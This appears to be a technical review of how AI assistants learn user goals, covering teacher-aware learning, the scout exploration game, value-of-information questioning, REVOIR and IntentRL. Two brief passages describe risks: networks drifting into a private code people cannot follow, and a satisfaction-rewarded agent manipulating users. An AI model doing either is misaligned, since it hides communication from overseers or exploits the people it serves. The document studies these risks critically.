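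$$p(d \mid \theta) \times q(d \mid \theta, D), \qquad q(d \mid \theta, D) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta V_\theta(d)\big)}{\sum_{d' \in D} \exp\big(\beta V_\theta(d')\big)}$$

The first, $p$, covers the literal content of the example, meaning how well $\theta$ explains it. The second, $q$, covers the choice, meaning how likely a teacher who wanted to teach $\theta$ would be to pick this example from the batch. $V_\theta(d)$ is the example's teaching volume, which measures how much closer it would bring the student's current parameters $\nu$ to $\theta$:

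$$V_\theta(d) = \|\nu - \theta\|^2 - \|\nu - \eta g_d - \theta\|^2$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient of the student's error on $d$. Moving the parameters a small distance against it reduces that error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The teacher can't see the student's parameters, so Yuan uses an approximation that needs only the student's predictions for the examples in the batch. With that approximation, the student's update is roughly:

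$$\nu' = \nu - \eta g_d - 2\beta\eta^2\big(g_d - \mathbb{E}_q[g]\big)$$

A naive student makes only the first change, $-\eta g_d$, which is ordinary gradient descent. The last term compares the chosen example with the average of the batch, weighted by how likely the teacher was to pick each example, and moves the student further towards what is distinctive about the chosen one. If $\beta$ is 0, the student assumes the teacher picks at random, and the term disappears.

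Yuan compared the two students on six kinds of task, including regression, image classification and inferring rewards on a grid. Both students had the same helpful machine teacher, which chose from batches of 20 examples. The teacher and student could represent the same example differently, as two robots with different cameras would. The teacher-aware student converged within 2,000 rounds, by which time the naive student had made only limited progress on most tasks. The teacher-aware student learned faster than the naive one even when it saw just one of the examples the teacher had passed over.

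Some of this advantage may come from taking bigger steps. Yuan set $\eta$ to 0.001 for both students and used values of $\beta$ around 10,000, tuned for each task. With those numbers, the factor in front of the last term is about 0.02, which is about 20 times the naive student's step size. A naive student with a higher $\eta$ would have been a useful comparison.

Yuan also tried an adversarial teacher, which gave correct labels but always picked the least helpful example. The naive student barely improved. The teacher-aware student still learned well, but only because Yuan had set its $\beta$ to a negative value, which built in the assumption that the teacher was adversarial. In practice, a student would have to find out whether its teacher is helpful.

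### Human teachers

In a test with people, Yuan used maps of 25 tiles, each coloured to show whether it was good, bad or neutral. Only the participant could see the true colours. In each round the program drew an arrow on each of ten random tiles to show which way to move from it, and the participant picked the arrow that would help the student most. Each participant taught the same map to both students.

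The teacher-aware student learned significantly more than the naive one on all five maps. It did less well with people than with the machine teacher, as expected, because its model of teaching described the machine. When a program picked the arrows at random, the student gained nothing by assuming that the teacher was helpful. Yuan attributes this to the student reading too much into the choices. This result also makes it less likely that the student succeeded with people only because it took bigger steps.

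These findings are more encouraging than those of Milli and Dragan, whose pragmatic robot did no better than a literal one even with people who were trying to teach. The task may explain the difference. Yuan's participants chose from ten arrows, so the student could know exactly which alternatives they had passed over. An assistant that receives a typed command has to guess which of the countless other possible commands the person considered.

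### What the proof guarantees

Yuan proved that a teacher-aware student ends a round at least as close to the correct parameters as a naive student who starts from the same place. The proof requires the following:

- The teacher picks the example with the greatest estimated teaching volume, and the student's own estimate ranks that example first too.
- Learning from the chosen example moves the student in a better direction than learning from the runner-up would.
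- The gradients are bounded, and $\beta$ is large enough.

A second result extends this to a whole course of learning, up to a small error. It also requires batches that closely represent the full data, a smooth measure of error, and a task in which a student who is ahead stays ahead after the best next example.

The theorem guarantees that the teacher-aware student does no worse, but gives no bound on how much better it does. The condition on $\beta$ weakens the guarantee further. As $\beta$ grows, the student becomes certain that the teacher would pick the chosen example, so the weighted average approaches that example and the extra term shrinks to nothing. The proof relies on this shrinking. In the experiments, Yuan kept $\beta$ low enough for the other examples to retain some weight, so the theorem doesn't explain the large speed-ups observed there.

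### Protocols that emerge from practice

So far the designer has supplied the student's model of the teacher. Yuan also had pairs of neural networks learn to model each other by playing reference games. In each game, the teacher sends one word to tell the student which of several candidates is the target, as with the three coloured objects in the previous section. The candidates were either sets of numbers or images of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and position.

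Training alternated between the two networks. With the student fixed, the teacher learned to predict how each message would change the student's belief and to send the most helpful one. Then the teacher stayed fixed while the student learned to interpret its choices. After three such phases, Yuan compared the pair with reimplementations of two earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of games in which the student picked the target.

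| Method | 4 number sets | 4 images | 7 number sets | 7 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ignores the other candidates | 79.1 | 86.9 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| Teacher considers the other candidates | 96.8 | 97.0 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
| Teacher and student model each other | 98.9 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 97.4 |

The gap was widest when the candidates were most alike. In the hardest tenth of the games with seven number sets, the networks that modelled each other succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with about 67% for the earlier methods.

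The networks learned to identify targets in the same order that calculating the recursive teaching dimension removes hypotheses. After the first phase, they could identify any target that had a unique word. The student then learned to rule out those targets when the teacher did not use their unique words, which made the next group identifiable. The networks remained weaker on targets that needed a further step of this reasoning, perhaps because such targets were rare in training.

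Networks that train together can drift into a private code that people could not follow. Yuan first taught the networks the ordinary meaning of each message, then let them adapt to each other. Yuan then tested whether the messages had kept these meanings by consistently swapping features in everything the student received, for example turning red into blue in both the message and the candidates. If they had, the swap would not affect accuracy. With four number sets, the swap lowered the networks' accuracy only from 98.1% to 97.5%, while the better of the earlier methods fell from 98.6% to 52.3%. With seven number sets, the accuracy of Yuan's networks fell from 88.2% to 73.9%, so their messages had partly lost their original meanings.

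### "Beyond Shannon's limits"

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that every communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Yuan and Zhu argue that a student who infers more than the literal content of a message exceeds this limit. In their proof, Alice sends Bob a message that narrows down the possible states of the world. Bob then also rules out the states for which Alice could have sent a shorter message.

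In the number-set example, picking out one of four equally likely sets takes 2 bits of information. A student who reads the message "5" literally can only narrow the sets to B and C, which gives 1 bit, while a teacher-aware student gets both bits. This is within Shannon's limit, because a message that can be any of six numbers can carry up to about 2.6 bits. With seven equally likely sets and still only six numbers to send, the student would pick the wrong set at least one time in seven, however well teacher and student understood each other.

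The extra bit depends on what the teacher and student already share. Yuan and Zhu point out that Shannon's sender and receiver share a codebook, which fixes in advance what each signal stands for. "3 for A, 1 for D, 6 for B and 5 for C" is such a codebook, and two machines that had it from the start would do just as well without modelling each other. The claim is therefore true if the comparison is with literal reading, but it is misleading about Shannon's limit.

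By modelling each other, the teacher and student can work out a codebook on the spot, and a new one whenever the candidates change. They need only the ordinary meanings of the messages and the assumption that the teacher is helpful. This is valuable for an assistant, because users don't agree on a codebook with it beforehand. But if the teacher isn't helpful, the extra bit of information the student infers can be wrong.

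### Knowing when to stop

Yuan and Zhu also ask when teaching should end, which they call the halting problem of learning. They take the name from computing, where Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yuan and Zhu offer stopping rules for three nested loops, but they don't prove anything comparable about learning.

The innermost loop covers a single message. Each side reasons about what the other meant, and stops when further reasoning changes nothing or would take more effort than asking. The middle loop covers a task and continues until the student's hypotheses, policy and utility are close enough to the teacher's. The outer loop runs across many tasks, as each side learns how the other teaches and learns. The networks in the reference games ran this outer loop when they took turns adapting.

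For a single task, the strictest rule is to stop when all the minds agree with each other and with the truth. Yuan and Zhu list several weaker rules that an agent might use instead:

- The teacher thinks the student already knows what the teacher knows.
- The student thinks there is nothing left to learn.
- The teacher thinks the student can't make further progress.
- The two find it too hard to reach common ground.
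- The student performs well enough in the real world.

The student can still be wrong even when the first two rules are both satisfied. Suppose the assistant mentions the missing backup in the middle of a long message, then updates its estimate of the user and treats the matter as settled. The user skims the message, sees nothing surprising and also treats the matter as settled, but still believes the backup exists.

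The last rule is safer because it relies on what the student can do. Yuan and Zhu suggest testing the student on tasks that the teaching didn't cover. For example, the assistant could ask how the user would recover a customer's record next month. If the user mentioned the backup, that would show they hadn't understood the warning.

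## Aligning values in both directions: the scout exploration experiment

A user can correct an agent's mistaken idea of their goals only after noticing the mistake, so an agent that learns from feedback also has to show what it has learned. Yuan and colleagues built a system that does both and tested it with people. In their Scout Exploration Game, three robot scouts learn what a human commander values from the proposals the commander accepts and rejects, and explain each proposal as they make it.

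The researchers call their aim bidirectional value alignment. The scouts' estimate of the commander's values should move towards the commander's true values, and the commander's estimate of the scouts' values should move towards the ones the scouts are using. Most explanation systems at the time worked in only one direction. They changed the user's understanding, as model reconciliation does by correcting the user's picture of the task, but the user's response rarely changed the machine's decisions.

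### The game

The scouts have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite one. A tile may hold a device, and the scouts can't tell what is on a tile until one of them gets close. They can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks. The goals conflict, since every detour for gold takes time.

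The scouts should trade off the goals according to the value weights, which represent how much each goal matters and sum to one. Only the commander sees these weights. The scouts begin with a weight of 0.25 for every goal. The commander sees the part of the map the scouts have uncovered but can't move the scouts.

In each round, the three scouts each propose a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. After a rejection, it makes a new plan with the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round because a commander who could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up would in effect be controlling the scouts directly.

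### Why the scouts propose their best current plan

To choose a plan, the scouts simulate a shortlist of joint plans for the whole team. For each plan $\tau$ they predict its features $f(\tau)$, meaning how far each of the four goals will have been achieved by the end of the game, averaged over what the unseen tiles might contain. They pick the plan with the highest weighted total:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \theta \cdot f(\tau)$$

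Here $\theta$ is the scouts' current estimate of the commander's weights. Because the total is linear in the weights, the scouts need only a single best estimate of each weight and can ignore how uncertain it is.

The proposals come from the same calculation, although a learner that can ask questions usually asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The most informative proposal tends to be one the scouts are very unsure about, and Yuan and colleagues expected such proposals to make the scouts look unreliable and mislead the commander about their values. When the scouts propose the plan they think is best, the commander can see their current estimate. If all three scouts propose to walk past the suspicious devices on a mission that is mainly about bombs, the commander can see that something is wrong and reject the routes.

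A robot may be able to learn quickly and also show people what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes robots that choose questions partly for what the answer will teach the robot and partly for what the question reveals to the human. They learned as quickly as robots that only maximised information gain, and people could tell which parts of the task the robot was still unsure about and when it was ready to use. Robots that chose questions only for what they revealed learned as slowly as robots that asked at random. The scouts' rule also ignores information gain, but it picks proposals for their value to the mission rather than for what they reveal. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare this rule with any other way of choosing proposals.

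### Learning from acceptance and rejection

Let $m_i$ be 1 if the commander accepts scout $i$'s proposal and 0 if not. The scouts add up the features of the shortlisted team plans that include the proposal, which gives $f_i^+$, and of the plans that leave it out, which gives $f_i^-$. A level-1 scout assumes that the commander considers each proposal separately and follows Boltzmann rationality, so the chance of acceptance is:

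$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f_i^+)}{\exp(\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f_i^+) + \exp(\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f_i^-)}$$

The scouts then adjust their weights to make the feedback they received more probable. The direction of the adjustment is $g(m)$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets its size:

$$g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_i (m_i - p_i)(f_i^+ - f_i^-), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \eta\, g(m)$$

When the user accepts a proposal, the scouts raise the weights of the goals it serves, and the increase is larger if the scouts expected a rejection. The scouts then project the result, replacing it with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one.

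A level-2 scout also expects the commander to be teaching. With three proposals there are eight possible combinations of answers. The scout works out how a level-1 scout would update after each combination, and assumes that the commander tends to choose the one that would bring the scouts closest to the true weights $\theta^*$:

$$q(m \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(-\beta_2\, \|\theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^*\|^2\big)$$

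The scouts look for weights that make both $p$ and $q$ large. This leads to the teacher-aware update from the previous section, with possible answers in place of a batch of examples:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_q[g]\big)$$

Since $q$ depends on the true weights, which the scouts don't know, they use the level-1 result $\theta + \eta\, g(m)$ as a stand-in.

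### One step in numbers

Suppose there are only two goals, saving time and exploring, and the scouts weight them at 0.5 each. One scout proposes a direct route. With this route, the features are (2, 0), meaning two units of progress on saving time and none on exploring. Without it, they are (0, 1). Let $\beta_1$ be 1, $\beta_2$ be 5 and $\eta$ be 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

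1. With the current weights, the proposal is worth 1 and the alternative 0.5. The scouts therefore expect the commander to accept with a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.62.
2. The commander accepts, so $g$ is 0.38 × (2, −1), or about (0.76, −0.38). Adding 0.2 times this to the weights gives (0.65, 0.42). Projection takes about 0.04 off each, and the level-1 result is (0.61, 0.39).
3. For level 2, the scouts also consider a rejection, for which $g$ would have been about (−1.24, 0.62). The squared distance between the weights after an acceptance and after a rejection is 0.2, so $q$ gives acceptance a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73.
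4. The average of the two values of $g$, weighted by $q$, is about (0.22, −0.11). Acceptance exceeds this average by (0.54, −0.27). Multiplying by $2\beta_2\eta^2$, which is 0.4, gives an extra adjustment of (0.22, −0.11). The weights become (0.87, 0.32), or (0.77, 0.23) after projection.

The same steps give the result of a rejection:

| Commander's answer | Level 1: time, exploring | Level 2: time, exploring |
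|---|---|---|
| Accepts the direct route | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| Rejects the direct route | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.85 |

With only one proposal, the level-2 correction points the same way as the level-1 change, so its effect here is the same as raising the learning rate from 0.2 to about 0.49. With three proposals, it can change the direction of the adjustment as well as its size.

The table also shows how a misunderstanding can mislead the scout. A commander who cares mostly about time might reject a winding blue line on the map without realising that it is the fastest route. A level-1 scout would then lower the weight on time to 0.31, and a level-2 scout would lower it to 0.15. A scout that infers more from each answer relies more on the commander knowing what the proposal is for.

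### Choosing the explanation

The scouts build explanations from templates, which they fill with content from the planner and from their current estimates, including their estimate of the commander's weights. They might use one template to say that a route is among the fastest they have considered, and another to add that it gives up some exploration and gold. Each template is labeled with features of its form, such as whether it names a target or compares the plan with an alternative.

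People differ in which form they find helpful, and their preferences can change during the game, so the explainer tracks each person's preference with a hidden Markov model. After every round, the participants rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. The explainer used the ratings to update its estimate of the preference and pick the template for the next round.

The scouts also use a shorter form of each explanation template for content the commander has seen before. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on how gestures develop between individuals. Many young chimpanzees, for example, start play by raising an arm as if to hit, and after enough repetitions the raised arm alone works as an invitation.

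A satisfaction rating measures whether people feel that an explanation helped, which they can feel even if they misunderstood it. The experiment can't show whether tracking satisfaction was useful, because Yuan and colleagues didn't include a group that received explanations chosen another way.

### What happened with 135 participants

Psychology students at two Californian universities took part for course credit. Each was assigned one of seven sets of weights. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to everything except gold. All the scouts used the same level-2 learning method, and the three groups of 45 students differed only in what the scouts told them.

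To measure learning, the researchers ranked the four goals by the scouts' weights and by the true weights, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | What the scouts provided | Correlation of scouts' weights with true weights | Participants' estimates of the scouts' weights | Average playing time |
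|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route, with a plain description | about 0.2 | Didn't improve | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | Also the route's main benefit | about 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Also its costs and how the scouts' weights were changing | about 0.5 | Improved, and were the most accurate | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts learned significantly more from participants who received explanations. The learning method was identical, so the difference must have come from the feedback. People who knew what a route was for gave answers that revealed more about their goals. For anyone building an assistant, the study's most useful finding is that explaining a proposal can improve what the agent learns from the reply.

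The correlations are easier to interpret as the number of goal pairs ranked in the right order. Four goals make six pairs, and guessing would get three right on average. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 3.6 correct pairs, 0.4 to 4.2 and 0.5 to 4.5. Explanations helped, but the scouts still got at least a quarter of the pairs wrong.

The correlations also levelled off about a quarter of the way through, after roughly four rounds, and the other dozen rounds added little. Yuan and colleagues present this as fast learning, which it is, but the early plateau may also be a drawback of always proposing the best current plan. Once the scouts have found the most important goal, their proposals may no longer test the order of the others. Yuan and colleagues didn't check this, and ties in the true weights could also have kept the correlations down.

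Participants learned the scouts' values more slowly than the scouts learned theirs. Every two rounds, participants set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' weights were. With full explanations, their accuracy levelled off about halfway through the game, and with brief ones, about three quarters of the way through. Participants who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end than at the start, which casts some doubt on the argument that best-plan proposals reveal the scouts' values.

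Full explanations gave participants a better grasp of the scouts' values than brief ones, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy reading the map and following three scouts to use the extra detail. Or the detail may not have changed their feedback, because a commander who can only accept or reject doesn't need to understand a route very well to choose the right answer. Full explanations also made the game almost ten minutes longer, so brief ones would be the better choice if only the scouts' learning mattered.

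Every five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. The scouts were certain to reach the destination and unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so participants had little reason to distrust them with or without explanations.

### Limits of the study

Every group of participants had level-2 scouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether level 2's extra correction helped, made no difference or did harm compared with level 1. Milli and Dragan found that a robot that expected teaching did no better than a literal one, which is a reason not to assume the correction helps. The rank correlation might also have missed a difference between the levels. In the worked step, both levels rank time above exploring, so they would score the same even though their weights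 are quite far apart.

Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 who failed attention checks during the game and another 13 whose alignment scores were far outside the usual range at some point. Seven of those 13 were in the full-explanation group, four in the proposal-only group and two in the brief-explanation group. Excluding people who weren't paying attention is normal, but excluding people for extreme scores on the outcome itself can make the groups look more consistent than they were.

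Participants were given the weights as four percentages on the screen, and someone who had such numbers in real life could type them in. Yuan and colleagues restricted the feedback to imitate situations in which people can't express their priorities in a form the machine can use, but people in those situations may also be less sure of their priorities than the participants were. The method also assumes that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of its features. If the goals interact, for instance if a little gold is worth having but a lot is no better, the formulas for planning and learning need to change. The study measured how well the two sides understood each other, but not whether this improved the missions.

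The experiment's most important limit for the database assistant is that nobody in the game was mistaken about the situation. As Yuan notes, the scouts share what they see with the commander in real time, so the method treats their beliefs about the map as identical. If the assistant proposed deleting the database and the user accepted because they believed in a backup that doesn't exist, the scouts' update would raise the weight on saving storage and lower the weight on keeping the records. A brief explanation wouldn't prevent this, since it would mention only the storage saved. A full explanation would add that the records will be lost, which this user needs to know. Including the downsides in full explanations made no clear difference to the scouts' learning, but in that game both sides already had the same facts.

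### Later work on two-way alignment

The explanations in the scout game gave the purpose of a proposal. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot says what it is unsure about. People teach it to carry a mug of coffee by guiding its arm by hand. They want to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and other people, but it's hard to attend to all four at once. If the mug's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was concentrating on something else.

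Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature $i$ its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path of the arm, $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures feature $i$ along it, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstrations fit any value of $\theta_i$ equally well. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated ones, where the demonstrator either did or didn't attend to it. It then names the feature that was probably neglected and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes the person paid close attention to the named feature and little to the others in the new demonstrations, and assumes the opposite for the original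 ones.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Only the last produced an improvement, averaging 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards. The average change was −0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after watching. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it needed help with, much as the commanders who saw only proposals failed to work out the scouts' values.

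But the better result depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. Without the assumptions about attention, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. With the same assumptions applied to all three conditions, the results didn't differ significantly. In the scout game, explanations improved the feedback itself. Here, the clearer benefit is that the robot can interpret people's demonstrations based on what it asked them to attend to. Participants didn't find this method less work, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Another five preferred watching the robot first, often because it gave them a concrete movement to fix.

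A person teaching a robot needs some idea of what the robot currently believes, and the kitchen model of Fisac and colleagues assumes that the person knows this exactly. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with an estimate. The simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief, updates each one as the robot would, and gives more weight to the guesses that best predict the robot's next action. In a simulated kitchen and a grid world, the robot learned the human's preferences better with this method than with three earlier ones.

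The change is mostly on the human's side. To keep the calculation manageable, the robot still acts as though the human knew its belief exactly. The results therefore depend on the human tracking the robot this carefully, and no real people took part.

Li and colleagues also varied $\beta$, which sets how rational the simulated human is. When $\beta$ was 0.5, the human acted too randomly for either side to learn much. The human's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 steps when $\beta$ was 10, compared with 140 when it was 5. But the robot's final estimate of the human's preferences was less accurate at 10 than at 5. The human can therefore know precisely what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the human's preferences, which fits the finding that full explanations helped the commanders without clearly helping the scouts.

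All these systems treat the person's values as fixed. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that people's trust, expectations and values change in response to what an agent does, and that the agent should plan for this. In their proposal, the hidden state includes the person's state of mind, and the agent receives one reward for progress on the task and another for the person's satisfaction. A robot that noticed a loss of trust might work more slowly for a while to regain it.

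So far this is mainly a proposal. In a preliminary study, students were told to drive a robot dog either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions gave ratings that correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people notice bad driving, but not that an agent can manage a person's trust over months or that the person's values shift.

Satisfaction also has a different role here than in the scout game, where the ratings affected only the form of the explanations. Once satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent can earn more reward by changing the person's state of mind instead of doing the task better. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to influence people for their benefit can also manipulate them. They argue that agents influence people whether or not anyone models it, and that modelling this influence would let designers set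 limits, for example on how quickly an agent may change a user's trust.

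## Deciding whether to ask the user or act

The scouts had to put proposals to the commander in every round, but most assistants can choose whether to interrupt the user. A question is only worth the interruption if the answer might change what the assistant does. The value of information is how much better the final outcome is expected to be if the assistant has the answer before it acts. Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of a long task as a special case, in which the value of the answer is weighed against the interruption and the delay.

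### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the theory to assistants built on language models. The agent holds a probability $b(\theta)$ for each goal $\theta$ the user might have, and $U(\theta, a)$ is how good action $a$ would be for a user with that goal. Acting now is worth:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If $b_y$ is the agent's belief after hearing answer $y$, the value of question $q$ is:

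$$VoI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the question's cost to the user, $c$. Otherwise it acts.

After the delete command, the database assistant put the probability that the user wanted to keep the records at about 0.53. Suppose that deleting is worth −10 if the user wanted to keep them and 5 if not, that archiving is worth 5 if the user wanted to keep them and 0 if not, and that having to correct the assistant afterwards reduces the value by 1. These values are invented, and the totals use the more precise probabilities 0.526 and 0.474.

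| What the assistant does | User wants the records | User wants them gone | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes now | −10 | 5 | −2.9 |
| Archives now | 5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Asks about the goal, then acts | 5 − c | 5 − c | 5 − c |
| Archives now, deletes if the user objects | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

If the user can't correct the assistant afterwards, the assistant's best option without asking is to archive, which has a value of 2.6. Asking has a value of 5 minus the penalty for asking, so it is better than archiving when the penalty is below about 2.4.

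If the user can correct the agent after it archives the records, a question with a penalty of 1 is no longer worth asking, because asking brings the total to 4.0 and archiving first brings it to 4.5. Every user would have to answer the question, but only the 47% who want the records gone would have to make a correction. This works because archiving is reversible, unlike deleting records that have no backup.

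Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the database held only test data and every outcome mattered a tenth as much, the assistant would be just as unsure about the goal, but asking would be worthwhile only if the question's burden on the user were at most 0.24. A common alternative, asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold, treats the two databases alike. Dong and colleagues compared the methods on guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat with a doctor (worth 10), recommending flights and shopping online. Calculating the value of information matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

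### Information that changes nothing

Many systems instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty:

$$IG(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(b_y)$$

$H$ is entropy, as in AutoToM's score. Suppose the database assistant doesn't know whether the user heard about the storage limit by email or from a dashboard, and considers them equally likely. Asking which it was would gain one bit of information, while asking whether the user wants the records would gain 0.998 bits. An agent that maximised information gain over everything it was unsure of would therefore ask how the user heard about the limit, even though the answer wouldn't change what it did.

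"Are you sure?" is worth nothing either, since the assistant would archive the records whichever answer it got.

If we leave out the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

A fact can matter a great deal to the user without being worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory whose records contain out-of-date prices. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Using the true price of maltose does change the recipe, so the agent should ask about that price.

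Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which a person or a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. An optimisation program works out which of these facts would change the best plan. Some of the facts that would change it have a "twin", a fact of the same form that would not. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best plan depends on whether vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not on whether vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

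Four leading language models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questions barely targeted the facts that mattered. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. Most of the failures therefore came from not uncovering the facts rather than from poor planning.

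### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do the calculation in ordinary language in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and gets the numbers from a language model. For example, the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or to one of several remakes.

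1. The language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program rescales the scores into weights that sum to one.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the immediate reward $R(b)$.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights to $b'$ and estimates how good its next answer would be.
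4. REVOIR compares the value of acting with the value of the best question:

$$V_{act}(b) = R(b) + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R(b')] - C_{correction}\big)$$

$$V_{ask}(b) = \mathbb{E}[V_{act}(b')] - C_{question} - C_{reply}$$

REVOIR asks only if $V_{ask}$ is higher than $V_{act}$. The term with $p$, the probability of a correction, drops out when the user can't correct the answer. Otherwise REVOIR sets $p$ to one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, which assumes that users correct the answer whenever that hypothesis is wrong. With the database numbers, $V_{act}$ is 2.6 + 0.47 × (5 − 1), which rounds to the 4.5 in the table.

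Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets, and an increasing penalty beyond it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous questions. REVOIR and its information-gain version had limits of 200 words to read and 100 to write. ReAct is a standard prompt that has a model reason before each step. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions + corrections, when possible | Score |
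|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.54 | 1.73 + 1.34 | 0.56 |
| Same system, using information gain | 5.32 | 0.54 | 5.66 + 1.25 | 0.58 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.54 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.57 |

The scores hardly differ, and answering without asking any questions scored 0.49. REVOIR asked less than half as many questions once it had information that the user could correct it, while the other two asked slightly more. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were also more correct than ReAct's.

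More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort under the ReAct prompt, it asked fewer questions, and very few above the "low" setting. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question they assumed the user was asking.

When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. Its direct answers with some reasoning scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation is often sensible for a factual question, but an assistant can't do so when the interpretations require incompatible actions, such as keeping or destroying a database.

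REVOIR's clearest success was in simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, for example for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR needed no training, but it used other users' preferences as examples to get these results. Without the examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%. The researchers had set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so REVOIR must have stopped asking mainly because it predicted that further answers would make little difference.

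REVOIR looks only one question ahead, but some facts are useful only in combination. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan for an agent that knows only the records, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent that valued each question separately could stop asking before it learned enough for the limit to matter.

### Training a model to ask

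REVOIR calls a language model many times before each decision. Training can instead teach the model to ask the user questions, although what it learns depends on what the reward measures.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a small model to question users before a research agent spends perhaps half an hour writing a report. They removed details from 50 detailed requests and expanded these into 2,347 turns of example dialogue. The reward for a question is mostly its similarity in meaning to the closest missing detail, with a bonus for asking one thing at a time. A second training stage, with a simulated user, penalises repeated and irrelevant questions.

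The questions improved the reports. OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 without clarification, 40.3 with its built-in questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's questions. But IntentRL always asks a fixed number of questions (nine worked best), so it never decides whether to ask. Its reward also gives full credit for finding a missing detail that wouldn't have changed the report, so the reward is closer to information gain than to the value of information.

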